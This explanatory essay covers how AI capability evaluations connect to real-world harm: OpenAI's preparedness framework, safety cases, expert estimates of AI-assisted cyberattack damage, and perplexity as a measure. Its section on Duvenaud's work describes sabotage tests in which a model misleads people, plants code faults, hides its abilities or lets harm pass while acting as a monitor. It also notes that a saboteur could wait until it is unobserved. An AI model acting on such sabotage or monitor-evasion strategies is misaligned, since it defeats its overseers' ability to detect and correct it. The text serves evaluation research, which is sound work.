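OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that really have the capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that the test flags. This is a good definition of closeness, and it covers ruling a capability in and ruling it out separately. OpenAI's framework gives no figure for either measure, and nobody can calculate them exactly without knowing which models have the capability. In practice, OpenAI treats a proxy as close if a more thorough test gives the same result. But the more thorough test is usually a proxy too, and both could miss the same thing.

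The framework may also lead OpenAI to check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. If a model doesn't reach the indicative threshold on any automated test, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A dangerous model that scores below these thresholds could therefore avoid the deep dive that would have exposed it. OpenAI partly guards against this by planning periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. It also treats the abilities it brings out in any single attempt as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

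Unclear evidence can be enough to act on. Once OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it could tighten its controls without first proving that the tests matched a real attack.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases.

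### Standards and stated confidence

In other industries, standards can define how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of ISO 26262, for electronics in cars, and DO-178C, for aircraft software. They note that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough.

Researchers haven't settled on a common method either. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, along with public evidence on ten leading models. They found no protocol covering several aspects of safety that anyone had applied consistently across those models. Organisations use different threat models, numbers of attempts and scoring methods. Ulurmak and Kurban think this matters for policy because the EU AI Act and guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, create a need for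 results that officials can interpret. A regulator comparing two developers' results might not know that one developer's tasks match the harmful tasks more closely than the other's.

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers state how confident they are in each part of a safety case. Closeness is then the probability that the claim "these tasks are representative" is true. They distinguish this from any probability stated within the claim itself. For example, a weather forecaster may predict a sunny day and also know that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. Similarly, a developer could make the strong claim that a model poses no cyber risk, probably with low confidence. It could have more confidence in a claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most some percentage.

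Barrett and colleagues' earlier calculation showed that confidence falls quickly when every part of an argument has to hold. They suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help. Suppose a developer has two separate proxies for one ability, and is 80% confident that each is representative enough to rule the ability out. If the proxies fail independently, the chance that at least one is representative enough is 96%. But if both rest on the same view of how an attack works, that chance could be as low as 80%.

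The probabilities still have to be estimated. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert opinions, with language models in place of the experts. Other people can rerun this procedure and inspect the reasoning more easily than they could with a private panel. The answers can still be wrong, though, and copies of a language model are likely to make the same mistakes.

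### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Experts can also translate a test score directly into an estimate of real-world risk. Nuclear engineers did something similar in 1975, when a study for the American regulator estimated the probability of reactor accidents by breaking them down into smaller events. Risk analysts have since applied the idea to cyberattacks with AI help. They estimate

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

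Some researchers split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. For each step, they first estimate how often attackers succeed without AI. Then they ask security experts how likely a given kind of attacker would be to succeed with a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A computer simulation combines the answers into a range of possible damage.

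In a trial on ransomware attacks against small businesses, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario. The estimated damage depended much more on scores from BountyBench, which uses real security flaws from companies' bug bounty programmes, than on scores from Cybench's puzzles. The analysts suggest that this is partly because the BountyBench tasks are harder and partly because their realism made them more informative to the experts.

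This method treats a proxy as close if its score changes an informed person's estimate of harm. This is useful because evaluators can compare proxies in terms of the decision they care about. But the method measures what experts believe about the proxies, so if experts all overrate realistic-looking tests, BountyBench will appear more informative than it is. The analysts had not yet compared their estimates with data on real incidents, and they assumed that defences stay the same as models improve.

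The trial also shows how closeness can shift between generations of models. The experts estimated that, without AI, gaining extra permissions on a machine was a bigger obstacle for attackers than moving between machines, and that the reverse was true with the best models of late 2025. If they are right, a task that stood for the bigger of the two obstacles would have come to stand for the smaller one.

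The experts could instead estimate the total damage directly, using everything they know about a model, including abilities that no benchmark score reflects. This might well be more accurate, since multiplying many uncertain guesses can compound their errors. But multiplying separate guesses lets a critic find the particular one she disagrees with.

### Duvenaud's proposal

*Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how a team at Anthropic struggled to set thresholds for narrow tasks. Persuading someone of a falsehood can be trivial if they trust the model and don't care much about the subject, but nearly impossible if they are an expert, and nobody knew which level of expertise a real attack would have to overcome. The team had even more trouble with rules that combined tests, such as counting hacking as worrying only above a certain skill level and together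 with certain levels of planning and social engineering. It found that it couldn't defend such rules.

The team spent months building four tests of whether a model could sabotage the people it works for. The model tries to steer a person towards a bad decision, insert faults into code, hide its dangerous abilities, or let harmful behaviour through while acting as a monitor. In the first two tests, an overseer looks for suspicious behaviour, as one would in real use. The team also measured how often innocent behaviour looked suspicious. It used detailed settings, such as large codebases, so that the model could choose its own strategy, which partly addresses the problem that an attacker has many routes available.

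Duvenaud proposes setting thresholds by collecting statistics on single interactions with the model and using them to simulate a year of use, with hundreds of thousands of interactions. The developer can then work backwards from an acceptable outcome for the year to the scores that would produce it.

Here is a much simplified, invented version. Suppose a harmful plan requires ten successful acts of sabotage, and the developer stops the model the first time the overseer catches it. Each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability *s*, gets caught with probability *c*, and otherwise fails harmlessly. The chance that the plan succeeds is

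(*s* / (*s* + *c*))¹⁰.

If *s* is 60% and *c* is 10%, the plan succeeds about 21% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the overseer would have to catch about 21% of attempts. This gives the developer a threshold for the test based on a limit on harm.

This is the most direct answer to the problem that measuring distance doesn't set a threshold, though somebody still has to choose the 5%. Closeness here means that interactions in the test have the same statistics as those in real use. The formula also assumes each attempt is independent, but a capable saboteur might wait for the one occasion when nobody is looking. Duvenaud says his team kept asking whether it was measuring the hard part of the skill at all. Colleagues had suggested that the hard part might be waiting for the right moment or predicting what will look suspicious. He calls the tests "toy" in an important sense and doesn't claim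 they fully solve the problem.

### Giving up on closeness to a task

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that doesn't try to resemble any harmful task. *Perplexity* reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* fragments a probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

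Measuring perplexity avoids having to list routes to harm, because new abilities of any kind tend to emerge as prediction improves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. But Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Developers' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also misses the large gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.
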